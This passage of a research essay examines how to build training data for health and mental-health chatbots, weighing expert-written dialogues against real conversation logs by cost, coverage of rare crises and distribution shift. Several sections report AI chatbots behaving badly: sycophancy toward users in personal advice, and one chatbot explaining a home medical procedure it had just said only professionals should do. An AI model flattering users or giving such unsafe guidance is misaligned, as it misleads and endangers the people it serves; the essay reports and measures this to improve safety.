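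OpenAI ran these comparisons on its own products, and they cover health questions in general, so they don't show that a model beats a good crisis counsellor over 40 messages. But they weaken the case for imitation in ordinary medicine, where training a strong model to copy physicians' replies could make it worse. Physicians may be more useful for spotting faults and setting standards, which is now much of their work for OpenAI. They have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and their comments become rubrics.

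### OpenAI's October 2025 update

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated replies, analysed them or advised on the general approach. OpenAI defined the types of harm, measured them, asked outside experts to check its definitions, retrained the model, and then measured again.

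OpenAI evaluated the results by estimating how often replies in real traffic didn't comply with its taxonomies, having clinicians compare replies to difficult conversations, and running automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies in real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Compliance on automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
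| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 97% |

The headline figure of 65% to 80% comes from the traffic estimates, which, like the automated tests, compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. Their figures are the best evidence that replies improved, because the other two methods measure how closely the model follows OpenAI's own guides. The clinicians' figures are also the smallest, and a fall of 39% leaves 61 undesired replies for every 100 that GPT-4o gave in the same difficult conversations.

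The jump from 27% to 92% makes the improvement look larger than it was. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which guaranteed a low starting score, and that language models did the grading. The GPT-5 model that scored 27% was the one OpenAI had described in August as an improvement on GPT-4o, with over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies.

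The update may also have made the model slightly worse in some respects. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. The share of safe replies about extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, although it rose in every other category of disallowed content that OpenAI reported.

OpenAI disclosed very little about the training data. It did not say how many ideal replies the clinicians wrote, whether those replies covered single messages or long conversations, what share of the training prompts came from real users, or how it combined imitation with scoring. It also did not publish the full taxonomies. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers a later model, describes the data in terms general enough to fit almost any mixture: public data, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.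 The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI also says almost nothing about what its tests contain.

The update shows that a large programme with expert help can improve replies, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from expert-written dialogues. OpenAI attributes the fall in poor replies about suicide to additional safeguards as well as to the improved model, and no published comparison separates the effect of the clinicians' writing from that of their ratings or the rest of the training.

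### When the experts disagree

Other studies have found much less agreement than the 71% to 77% among OpenAI's clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model-written replies on eight scales, using a shared rubric and the same instructions. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree no more than chance, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists agreed most about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and least about suicide and self-harm.

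The raters were careful, and each had a coherent view of good care, but they differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how firmly they thought a model should direct people. Schools of therapy differ in similar ways. If the user who stopped lithium insists that they have never thought so clearly, a cognitive behavioural therapist might help them test the belief against the evidence, while a person-centred counsellor might first reflect how good it feels. Advice to call a crisis line, see a psychiatrist this week or go to hospital also means different things in different countries, so a model trained on a corpus from one association learns the practice of that association's country.

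Averaging experts' ratings can favour a reply that none of them ranked first. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a directive reply 5 out of 5 and an exploratory reply 1, a second does the reverse, and both give 3.5 to a bland reply that recites a hotline number. The bland reply averages 3.5 and the other two average 3, so a reward model trained on the averages would favour the bland one.

Narrower questions help in some cases. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies and agreed closely on how much each one soothed the user (kappa 0.80), but much less on how much it endorsed the user's view (0.40), which matters more when the user has a delusion. The interval around the second figure is 0.04 to 0.64, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to quite good.

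*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, but the raters were not clinicians. Their agreement shows that the criteria are clear enough for lay people to apply, not that another group of psychiatrists would have chosen the same ones. Experts may disagree about what a rubric should contain, and agreement between the raters who use it doesn't measure that disagreement.

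Some disagreement comes from the test cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined physicians' verdicts on whether replies met given criteria. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A team can therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the user's age, medication or country to the conversation, but it can't expect to remove most of it this way, because such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation.

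When clinicians disagree, the best approach is probably to keep their ratings separate and record each clinician's reasons. If two defensible replies remain, both can go into the training data, or the model's reply can be a question to the user that determines which one fits.

### What the two sources cost

The cost of *n* expert-written dialogues is roughly

$$C_{\text{written}} = F + n\,w\,(h + r)$$

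where *F* is the fixed cost of guidelines, training and management, *w* is a clinician's hourly pay, and *h* and *r* are the hours it takes to write and review one dialogue. For conversation logs, a similar estimate is

$$C_{\text{logs}} = F + L + n\,(s + d + w\,c)$$

Here *L* covers legal work and secure storage, *s* is the cost of searching for one usable conversation, *d* is the cost of de-identifying it, and *c* is the hours a clinician spends on it. *F* appears again because clinicians also need agreed standards to judge logged replies.

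Published pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists the rates that platforms advertised to US residents on 4 December 2026. In a category combining law, medicine and finance, they ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports listings of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys. Academic projects can pay much less. *CounselTraj* (2026) paid psychology undergraduates 50 yuan (about $7) an hour to evaluate counselling dialogues.

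At a middling rate of $120 an hour, a thousand dialogues would cost $350,000 if each took two hours to write and half an hour to review. An hour-long role-play between two people would also take two person-hours. The total assumes that *F* is $50,000, made up of 20 hours of preparation for each of ten clinicians ($24,000) and $26,000 for management and software. It would be about $91,000 at $24 an hour and $836,000 at $300, before any platform fee. Using three reviewers per dialogue instead of one, a reasonable precaution given how often experts disagree, would raise the $350,000 figure to $470,000.

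The estimate for logs assumes $100,000 for legal work and storage. Crises are rare, so it also assumes that a model screens 10,000 conversations for each one the team keeps, which costs $10 at a tenth of a cent per conversation. A clinician spends five minutes on each of two candidates ($20), and a trained assistant spends 15 minutes checking the chosen one for identifying details ($7.50). Five minutes is realistic for a quick judgement. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), annotators took five to ten minutes to rate ten replies to a mental health conversation. If the clinician also replaces the chatbot's replies, that adds an hour of writing and half an hour of review.

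| Conversations | Expert-written dialogues | Logs, with a clinician accepting or rejecting them | Logs with new replies by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $80,000 | $154,000 | $172,000 |
| 1,000 | $350,000 | $188,000 | $368,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,050,000 | $525,000 | $2,325,000 |

With these assumptions, expert-written dialogues are cheapest for a small project. Accepted logs become cheaper at about 400 conversations, but only if enough of the chatbot's own replies are good. If clinicians have to rewrite the replies, logs become cheaper only at about 1,200 conversations, and the saving stays modest because most of the money goes on clinicians' time. Price is a poor reason to choose real messages, though they may still be worth paying for. These thresholds would be lower for a company that already stores its logs and has lawyers on staff, and higher for a hospital starting from nothing.

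KokoroChat's sessions took about 13,200 hours of participants' time, and the training course took another 4,800. Under the model, that time would have cost $2.2 million at $120 an hour. Qi and colleagues avoided this cost because the counsellors got practice and feedback in return, an unusual arrangement that other training institutes could copy. Therabot's developers report more than 100,000 hours of work on their chatbot, which would cost $12 million at the same rate.

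### How few examples can be enough

Projects like these would be much cheaper if a few hundred dialogues were enough. The classic evidence that they might be is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 examples. Most came from internet forums and guides, and the team wrote 250 themselves. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%. The team argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

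LIMA's thousand training examples were enough to teach the model a helpful tone, but only 13 of them were related to safety. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts and was more likely to fail when the harmful intent was implicit. The 13 examples didn't teach it to recognise implicit danger, which makes up much of the danger in sensitive domains.

Later work supports the emphasis on quality but qualifies the claim about quantity. In the KokoroChat experiment, training on 2,601 higher-quality dialogues produced a better model than training on 6,471 of mixed quality. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with 200 good examples, which suggests that a small set can restore behaviour a model already had. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that performance on mathematics, coding and other tasks kept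 improving with more fine-tuning examples, although each addition helped less than the one before.

A few hundred carefully written dialogues may therefore be enough to teach a capable model to slow down, ask about safety and stop flattering users, but they can't cover every drug, culture and kind of crisis. A sensible team would start with a small set, test the model on a wide range of situations, and spend the rest of its budget on the ones where it fails.

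### When the underlying model changes

Developers replace their models every few months, so a dataset has to stay useful for later models. The user side, the guidelines and most of the rubrics can be reused. Repeating the fine-tuning costs little by comparison, at least for small models. Qi and colleagues trained theirs on four graphics processors by adjusting a small set of added weights.

Old expert-written replies may not suit a newer model. A clinician's answer that improved a 2024 model could make a 2026 model worse if the newer model already writes better ones, so the team should have clinicians compare the new model's replies with the old ones before reusing the old ones for training. Ratings also go out of date, because they describe the mistakes of a model that nobody uses any more. A reward model trained on replies that were too agreeable may not give low scores to a newer model's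 replies when they are too cold.

Tests need renewing most often. A test built around the old model's failures may miss the new model's, and when scores are already high, it can show little improvement. OpenAI has responded by adding tests in which another model plays a distressed user and adapts to each reply, which can expose failures nobody scripted. It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. To find out whether a new model handles the lithium conversation better, a team therefore has to run the old and new models on the same test and have clinicians read both sets of replies.

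## Which situations each source contains

A thousand good dialogues about bipolar disorder may include nobody who is pregnant, nobody asking on behalf of a brother and nobody writing in Portuguese. Coverage is the share of the situations a model will meet that its training data contains in sufficient number:

$$C = \sum_s p_s\,[n_s \ge k]$$

Here *p*<sub>s</sub> is the share of future conversations that involve situation *s*, *n*<sub>s</sub> is the number of training examples of it, and *k* is the number the model needs. The bracket equals 1 if there are enough examples and 0 otherwise.

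This formula counts a missed crisis the same as a missed question about vitamins. A developer can correct for that by multiplying each *p*<sub>s</sub> by the harm a bad reply would do, then dividing by the sum of these products. Suppose crises make up 0.15% of conversations and a bad reply to one does 1,000 times as much harm as a bad reply in any other conversation. A dataset that covers everything except crises has a coverage of 99.85% before the correction and 40% after it.

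Models can reply well in situations their training data barely covers, because they generalise. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training two models on synthetic conversations about relationships. The rate of sycophancy in relationship advice halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and also fell in other kinds of advice. Other things changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the new data may not explain the whole fall. A general habit, such as not flattering people, probably transfers more easily than a specific fact, such as which painkillers are risky with lithium.

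A random sample of conversation logs may contain too few examples of a rare situation, even if thousands of people are in it. Experts can write as many examples of that situation as they like, but only if they think of it.

### The arithmetic of rare conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 700 million, which would make these groups about 490,000 and just over a million people.

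These are percentages of users, not conversations. If everyone had 20 conversations a week and each person at risk showed the signs in only one, the share of conversations would be 0.0075%, not 0.15%. OpenAI's estimate for messages, 0.05%, isn't directly comparable because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

If a situation makes up a share *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* contains *np* examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is

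$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

Suppose, generously, that 0.15% of all conversations showed signs of suicidal planning and that 1% of those came from women who had recently given birth. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 1.5 such examples on average and would have about a 22% chance of containing none. A developer would need 200,000 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one example, and about 2.6 million for a 95% chance of at least 30. If only 0.0075% of all conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, a sample of 100,000 would have a 93% chance of containing no examples.

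This calculation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that each conversation is independent. In one of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's analyses, 107 Brazilians supplied 2,772 health conversations, or about 26 each. A model learns less from thirty examples when they come from two people instead of thirty. Anthropic addressed this by filtering for unique users, which reduced a sample of a million conversations to about 639,000.

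A company with hundreds of millions of users has many conversations about these situations, though they are hard to find. Outside researchers have much less to search. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) filtered WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of logs, to create HealthChat-11K, a set of 10,965 health conversations. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) puts this at roughly 0.55% of the two million original conversations. Health made up 7.7% of the complete ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected. Part of the gap comes from Paruchuri's filters, which removed conversations that were not in English or were labeled toxic.

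### Searching for rare cases

Developers can avoid reading millions of ordinary conversations by using a classifier, a model that labels each conversation as relevant or not. Suppose a million conversations include 1,500 with signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier finds 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 1,200 relevant conversations and 9,985 irrelevant ones, so only about one in nine is relevant. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more people, which is why OpenAI accepts some false alarms.

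The missed conversations are a bigger problem for training, because they differ from the ones the classifier finds. For example, half the people at risk might say they want to die, while the other half ask how to rehome a dog quickly and mention that their papers are in order. If the classifier finds 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, explicit messages will make up 83% of the training set. The new model will then be weak at recognizing indirect messages, as the classifier was.

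The language in people's chat logs can reveal little about whether they are depressed. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had completed a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms. Their best language-based model identified 49% of the people with at least moderate symptoms. Only 34% of the people it flagged had such symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants. Recognising a depressed person is harder than recognising a conversation about suicide, since someone can be depressed and never mention it to a chatbot. Even among participants with at least moderate symptoms, only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health.

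A developer can look for a classifier's blind spots by reading a random sample of what it rejected. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) did this after using GPT-5 to search 33,090 questions from a Reddit medical forum for ones that rested on a false assumption. The search kept 1,103 questions and rejected nearly 32,000. A physician read 60 of the rejected questions and found one that should have been kept. If one in 60 of all the rejected questions belonged in the dataset, the search missed about 530, or a third of the total that belonged. Because the physician read so few, the true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to nearly 3,000. When relevant cases are rare, the sample of rejected conversations has to be much larger than 60.

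### What people ask that experts may not think to write

An expert inventing a message about lithium might write "I've stopped taking it. Is that safe?" A real user may instead ask how much magnesium to take now that they are off lithium, which assumes that magnesium can replace it. Paruchuri and colleagues found that leading questions, such as whether a particular drug will work for a condition, made up about 23% of messages asking about treatment and appeared in about 33% of the conversations containing at least one message about treatment.

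Many leading questions are harmless because they suggest a good treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions. One judged the suggested treatment inappropriate in 26 and the other in 28, but they agreed on only 18. In one conversation, a parent wanted to carry out a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot replied that only professionals should do the procedure, but then explained how to do it.

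The forum questions in *MedRedFlag* contain other false assumptions. One person with a small lump under their arm asked for the best lymphoma treatments. Another, who had diabetes and a red, injured toe, asked how to remove a splinter but needed urgent care. Physicians on the forum addressed the assumption first, whereas language models often warned about it but still answered the original question. Expert-written dialogues can teach models to reply as the physicians did, but only if the experts anticipate the false assumption.

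People also leave out facts they don't know are important. In HealthChat-11K, one user asked how to lower a blood test result and only later mentioned that their clinician had called the result genetic and said nothing could be done. Paruchuri and colleagues don't count how often this happens, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella provide a related figure. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro score the safety of ChatGPT's health replies twice, first using only the current conversation and then adding what the user had revealed in earlier ones. About a quarter of the replies rated safe the first time were rated unsafe for that user the second time.

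The largest change was in conversations about fitness and lifestyle, where the share of high-risk replies rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Advice on fasting, for example, may suit a healthy adult but endanger someone who mentioned an eating disorder last month. Clinicians did not check these scores, and the users with enough history to analyse already had riskier conversations than average. Still, the result suggests that experts writing dialogues could easily overlook harmless questions from people for whom the usual answer is dangerous. A model can also learn to ask for missing context. In a comparison with 130 participants, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that people preferred a model that did this to the model it was based on.

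In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. About 41% of all the conversations asked for general information, and it can be unclear whether these users were asking about their own health. For example, a question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, could come from a student or from someone who has just taken it.

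A conversation can also have several purposes. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as affective, meaning that people sought advice, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay for emotional reasons. Some people in the counselling conversations were struggling with anxiety, while others were professionals drafting clinical documents. Some long counselling conversations gradually turned into companionship. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that, in every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also involved personal advice. A conversation about a bad week at work could cover how to handle a colleague, how to get promoted and signs of serious burnout. An expert working from a list of topics would probably write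 a separate dialogue for each.

In about 6% of the conversations in Anthropic's 2026 study, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. The 2.9% figure is based on a different definition. Users pushed back against Claude's advice in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, so a dialogue in which the invented user accepts the first answer leaves out the kind of exchange in which Claude was sycophantic more often.

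Clinicians may also overlook practical questions and the time of day. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that people send ChatGPT nearly two million messages a week about health insurance, and that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours. Telling someone to call their psychiatrist may be good advice during the day but no use at three in the morning, when the clinic is closed.

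### Who is missing from the logs

Training logs leave out people who refuse to let a company train on their conversations and people who don't trust the chatbot enough to confide in it. These groups may include the people with the most to lose from exposure, such as someone whose partner reads their messages or a doctor with an addiction. It is unclear how many people with sensitive questions opt out. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) notes that people worry less about emotional disclosures than about financial data, so some who stay in the logs may not have weighed the risk.

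Public logs are even more selective. People who used WildChat's free chatbot saw a notice that their conversations might be published, and Paruchuri and colleagues suspect that such notices make people more guarded. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users are over-represented in WildChat compared with a random sample of Copilot users.

Language filters remove many more people. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, 478,498 of WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations are in English, and HealthChat-11K excludes the rest. About 45% of the conversations in the Copilot sample were in English, so an English-only filter would have removed more than half.

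Translation can't fill this gap, because people in different countries bring different problems. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 17.2% of health conversations in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Brazilian data but 1.8% in their Nigerian data. Nigerians may have just as many emotional problems but take them to family, a church or nobody. The participants were paid crowd workers, and those in India and Pakistan were disproportionately young and male.

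A service's audience also limits which situations its logs contain. Claude is open only to adults, so its logs should contain few conversations with suicidal teenagers. *Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied 16,074 conversations with a children's health chatbot that was free to anyone in China. About two-thirds of the children lived in Chongqing, where the hospital that helped develop the chatbot is located.

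### Who is missing from expert-written sets

Clinicians are most familiar with the people who reach them. Anthropic found users who said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, and a psychiatrist may rarely meet such people. The experts who write training dialogues may also come from only a few countries or specialties, and may invent patients who resemble their own.

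*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) looked for gaps in six public sets of health questions used for testing rather than training. Together, the sets contained search queries, forum posts, questions about fitness trackers and the conversations in HealthBench. Of the 18,707 questions from consumers, 96.4% were in English, 6.4% concerned children and 4.6% concerned people over 65. Only 25 mentioned tuberculosis. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, whereas parents asked Wei's chatbot to interpret a medical report in 15.7% of conversations.

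Suicidal thoughts appeared in 73 questions, or 0.39%. Of these, 62 came from a set of 5,099 forum posts by real people, and at most nine came from the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, which experts designed. HealthBench's developers may have left crises to other tests, but the comparison shows that experts don't always include rare situations, even though they can.

### Covering situations by design

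Experts can cover rare situations by listing the features that matter and combining them in a grid. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presents 19 mental health cases in three versions each, as a clinician, a relative and the patient would describe them. It also includes ordinary grief three weeks after the death of a spouse, which can show whether a chatbot recommends treatment to people who don't need it. *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing medical chatbots, combines 37 scenarios about hearing problems with five types of user. Another 14 scenarios cover pregnancy and the months after birth, including psychosis and suicidal thoughts. Both are for testing, but the same grids could guide the writing of training dialogues. Google's developers added simulated cases to the training of AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, partly to cover conditions that real transcripts lacked.

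A grid of ten situations, ten countries, five levels of severity, four age groups and three types of person asking has 6,000 combinations. At the earlier estimate of $300 in clinicians' time per dialogue, writing them all would cost $1.8 million. Software testers face the same problem and often cover every pair of features instead of every combination, which here would take only 100 dialogues and cost $30,000. Every situation would then appear with every country and every age group, but many combinations of three features would be missing. Clinicians should therefore add the dangerous ones by hand, such as mania in a pregnant woman who has stopped taking lithium.

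### Estimating what is still missing

The simplest way to check the experts' list for gaps is to count how many conversations in a fresh random sample of real ones fit none of its situations. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 by having Claude judge which of 116,015 conversations were emotionally significant, independently of Anthropic's own categories. Those categories covered 86% of the conversations Claude judged significant. Many of the rest were requests for medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic had deliberately left out. A developer building a medical chatbot would want to include the emotional requests for medical information.

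A list of broad categories can hide gaps in coverage. The nine categories in Anthropic's 2026 study covered 98% of requests for personal guidance, but "health and wellness" could include anything from sleep advice to an overdose. A more detailed list can also miss rare situations. If all of 3,000 random conversations fit the list, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of conversations fall outside it (3 divided by the sample size), but that 0.1% could include more than 60 situations as rare as the new mothers in the earlier example.

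The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next conversation involves a situation not yet seen, based on how many situations have appeared exactly once. If clinicians sort 2,000 random conversations by situation and find 60 situations with a single example each, that chance is about 60/2,000, or 3%. The estimate depends on how finely they sort the conversations, and it doesn't show whether the unseen situations are dangerous.

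A developer can estimate how many cases of a known kind a search has missed by running a second, different search and comparing the results, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and recatch animals. If a classifier finds 200 relevant conversations, a separate search finds 150, and 100 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. The two searches together found 250, so they missed about 50. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same people, such as those who never mention death.

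None of these methods can detect people who don't use the chatbot, so developers also need outside figures, such as helpline and clinic records. Rajkomar and colleagues compared test questions with a national survey of visits to American doctors. Chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits, but managing a chronic disease was the purpose of only 5.5% of the test questions. Chatbot users don't need to match clinic patients exactly, but a gap that large is a good reason for developers to look for the missing conversations or ask experts to write them.

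## How expert-written conversations differ from real ones

A dataset can cover a situation but present it in a way that users rarely do. An expert might write "I stopped taking my lithium nine days ago, I feel wonderful and I'm resigning tomorrow." A real user might paste a resignation letter, ask for a stronger last sentence, and mention the lithium six messages later or never. A systematic difference like this between a model's training conversations and its conversations with users is called a distribution shift.

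### What users say and what counts as a good reply

If *h* is the conversation so far and *r* is the reply, the probability of finding a particular pair in a dataset is

$$p(h, r) = p(h)\,p(r \mid h)$$

The first factor describes what users say, and the second describes the replies they get. Either can differ between training and use.

The pasted letter is an example of a shift in what users say. The right response is still to ask about sleep and lithium, but the model may not detect that the letter calls for those questions. Developers can find this kind of shift by comparing expert-written user messages with real ones, without evaluating any replies, and they can often reduce it by adding more varied messages to the training data.

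A shift in what counts as a good reply is harder to detect. A counsellor who has known a client for a year can answer "I've stopped the lithium" with "What happened last time?" A chatbot in a first conversation has no information about whether the client has stopped before. The client's words are the same in both cases, so comparing messages would not reveal the difference. Someone qualified has to notice that the counsellor's reply doesn't suit a first conversation and write a new one.

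### Measuring a shift

Researchers often sort passages of text into categories and compare how common each category is in two datasets. The Jensen–Shannon divergence turns the comparison into one number:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

*P*<sub>i</sub> and *Q*<sub>i</sub> are the shares of category *i* in the two datasets, and *M*<sub>i</sub> is the average of the two shares. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the datasets have no category in common.

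Suppose that 20% of invented clients' passages are sad, compared with 50% of real clients' passages. The average shares are 35% sad and 65% not sad. The sum for invented clients is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65), or about 0.078. The same sum for real clients is about 0.068. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.073. If 43% of the invented passages were sad, the divergence would be 0.0036.

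Two random samples from the same source differ slightly. Researchers can measure how much by repeatedly splitting the real conversations in half at random and calculating the divergence between the halves. A divergence between expert-written and real conversations is evidence of a difference between the sources only if it is larger than most of the divergences between halves.

### GEMCo: invented and real e-mail counselling

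In *GEMCo*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) used this method on German e-mail counselling. Two experienced counsellors wrote 50 cases together, including both sides of each exchange, and a third professional checked that they were realistic. For another 36 conversations, 34 counsellors exchanged e-mails over four weeks with 13 trained students who played clients. The team compared both sets with 124 real conversations donated by clients.

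| | Written by experts | Role-played | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 | 36 | 124 |
| Messages per conversation | 8.1 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Words per client message | 214 | 139 | 345 |
| Words per counsellor message | 377 | 274 | 356 |

Real clients wrote longer messages than invented clients did, and the length varied more from one message to the next. But their conversations were shorter. Nearly a quarter ended after at most two messages, usually one from the client and one from the counsellor, whereas all the invented conversations reached a proper ending. A counsellor in an invented case can save a question for the third e-mail because the conversation is certain to last that long. A model that learns to hold questions back in this way may leave something important out of the only reply a real person reads.

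The team then used a program to split the messages into passages. One classifier sorted the counsellors' passages into nine kinds of act, such as clarifying the problem or offering help, and another sorted the clients' passages into six emotions and a neutral category. The divergence between the invented and real conversations was 0.0035 for counsellors' acts and 0.0036 for clients' emotions. Random halves of the real data diverged by an average of 0.0016 for acts and 0.0013 for emotions. Both divergences between invented and real conversations were larger than at least 95% of those between random halves, so the invented conversations differ from the real ones, though not by much.

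Most of the difference between the role-plays and the real conversations lies with the clients, even though those two scores make counsellors and clients look equally realistic. Invented counsellors shared 34.2% of their vocabulary with real ones, about the same as the 34.6% shared between two halves of the real counsellors' messages. For clients, the figures were 30.2% and 32.2%. In the role-plays, 6.9% of client passages expressed sadness, compared with 12.7% in the real conversations, and 17.1% expressed surprise, compared with 12.1%. Real clients tended to begin sad, afraid or angry and become happier, while the students tended to open with surprise and keep restating the problem they had been assigned. The clients invented by the two counsellors were closer to real ones, but slightly too cheerful.

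This is to be expected, since the counsellors were doing their usual job and only the clients had to pretend. In *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training*, Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2025) report the same weakness in trainee therapists' practice role-plays. They write that these rarely resemble the people trainees will meet, and that even trained actors often seem less realistic. They propose having AI play the client. One of them works for ReflexAI, which makes such simulations.

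Sorting passages into a few categories also hides differences in how people write. Steigerwald and colleagues therefore used MAUVE, a score that compares the embeddings of two sets of texts and equals 1 when the sets are indistinguishable. Two halves of the real messages scored 0.94 against each other. Against the real messages, the expert-written ones scored 0.65 and the role-played ones 0.20. The role-plays' score stayed the same when the team compared them with real messages of similar length, so length didn't explain why it was low.

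### GEMCo as training data

Steigerwald's team also fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, on the 342 counsellor messages in the invented conversations. The fine-tuned and original models each wrote a reply at every point where a counsellor had replied in the real conversations. A larger Mistral model then compared the replies in pairs, with their sources hidden.

Fine-tuning on fewer than 350 invented examples made the model's replies only modestly better in the judge's view. The judge preferred them to the original model's replies in 57% of comparisons. It preferred the human counsellor's reply to the fine-tuned model's in 68%, and to the original model's in 77%. MAUVE scores suggested a much larger change in how closely the model sounded like a German e-mail counsellor. Measured against the human replies, the fine-tuned model's replies scored 0.74 and the original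 model's scored 0.21. Two sets of human replies scored 0.82 against each other.

No professional counsellor rated the replies, so the experiment doesn't show that clients would get better help. The emotion classifier is also unreliable. It scored 0.45 out of 1 at distinguishing 28 emotions, although merging them into seven groups probably removes some of the errors. The corpus covers only a few fields, mainly family, youth and addiction counselling.

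In a sensitive domain, the most serious limitation of the divergence is that it depends almost entirely on common categories. If one passage in a thousand mentioned suicide in the real conversations and none did in the invented ones, the divergence would be about 0.0005, less than half the average divergence between two random halves of the real data. Steigerwald and colleagues therefore don't claim that their corpus matches the real conversations in rare categories.

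### Plausible endings, weaker responses

A conversation can contain the right mixture of acts and emotions and still be unrealistic, because the two people don't affect each other as real people would. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in ten sets of counselling dialogues. Language models wrote both sides of seven sets, so the results concern synthetic dialogues and apply only indirectly to expert-written ones. Of the other three, one contains demonstrations by professionals, and another combines real counsellors' turns with client turns that GPT-4o rewrote. The third, ESConv, was the standard of comparison and contains 1,300 chats in which trained crowdworkers supported people with personal problems.

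In ESConv, 67% of conversations ended with the person seeking support in a positive mood. Synthetic dialogues often also ended this way, but the rate depended heavily on how developers generated them. It was 84% in the dialogues Qiu and Lan made by having GPT-4 play both roles, and 20% in a set Gong's team made with separate models for client and counsellor.

The team then measured how much a supporter's behaviour reveals about the other person's next mood. A model labelled the emotion in each message, and the team converted the labels into low, medium or high distress. They calculated the conditional mutual information

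$$I(X_t;\,Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)$$

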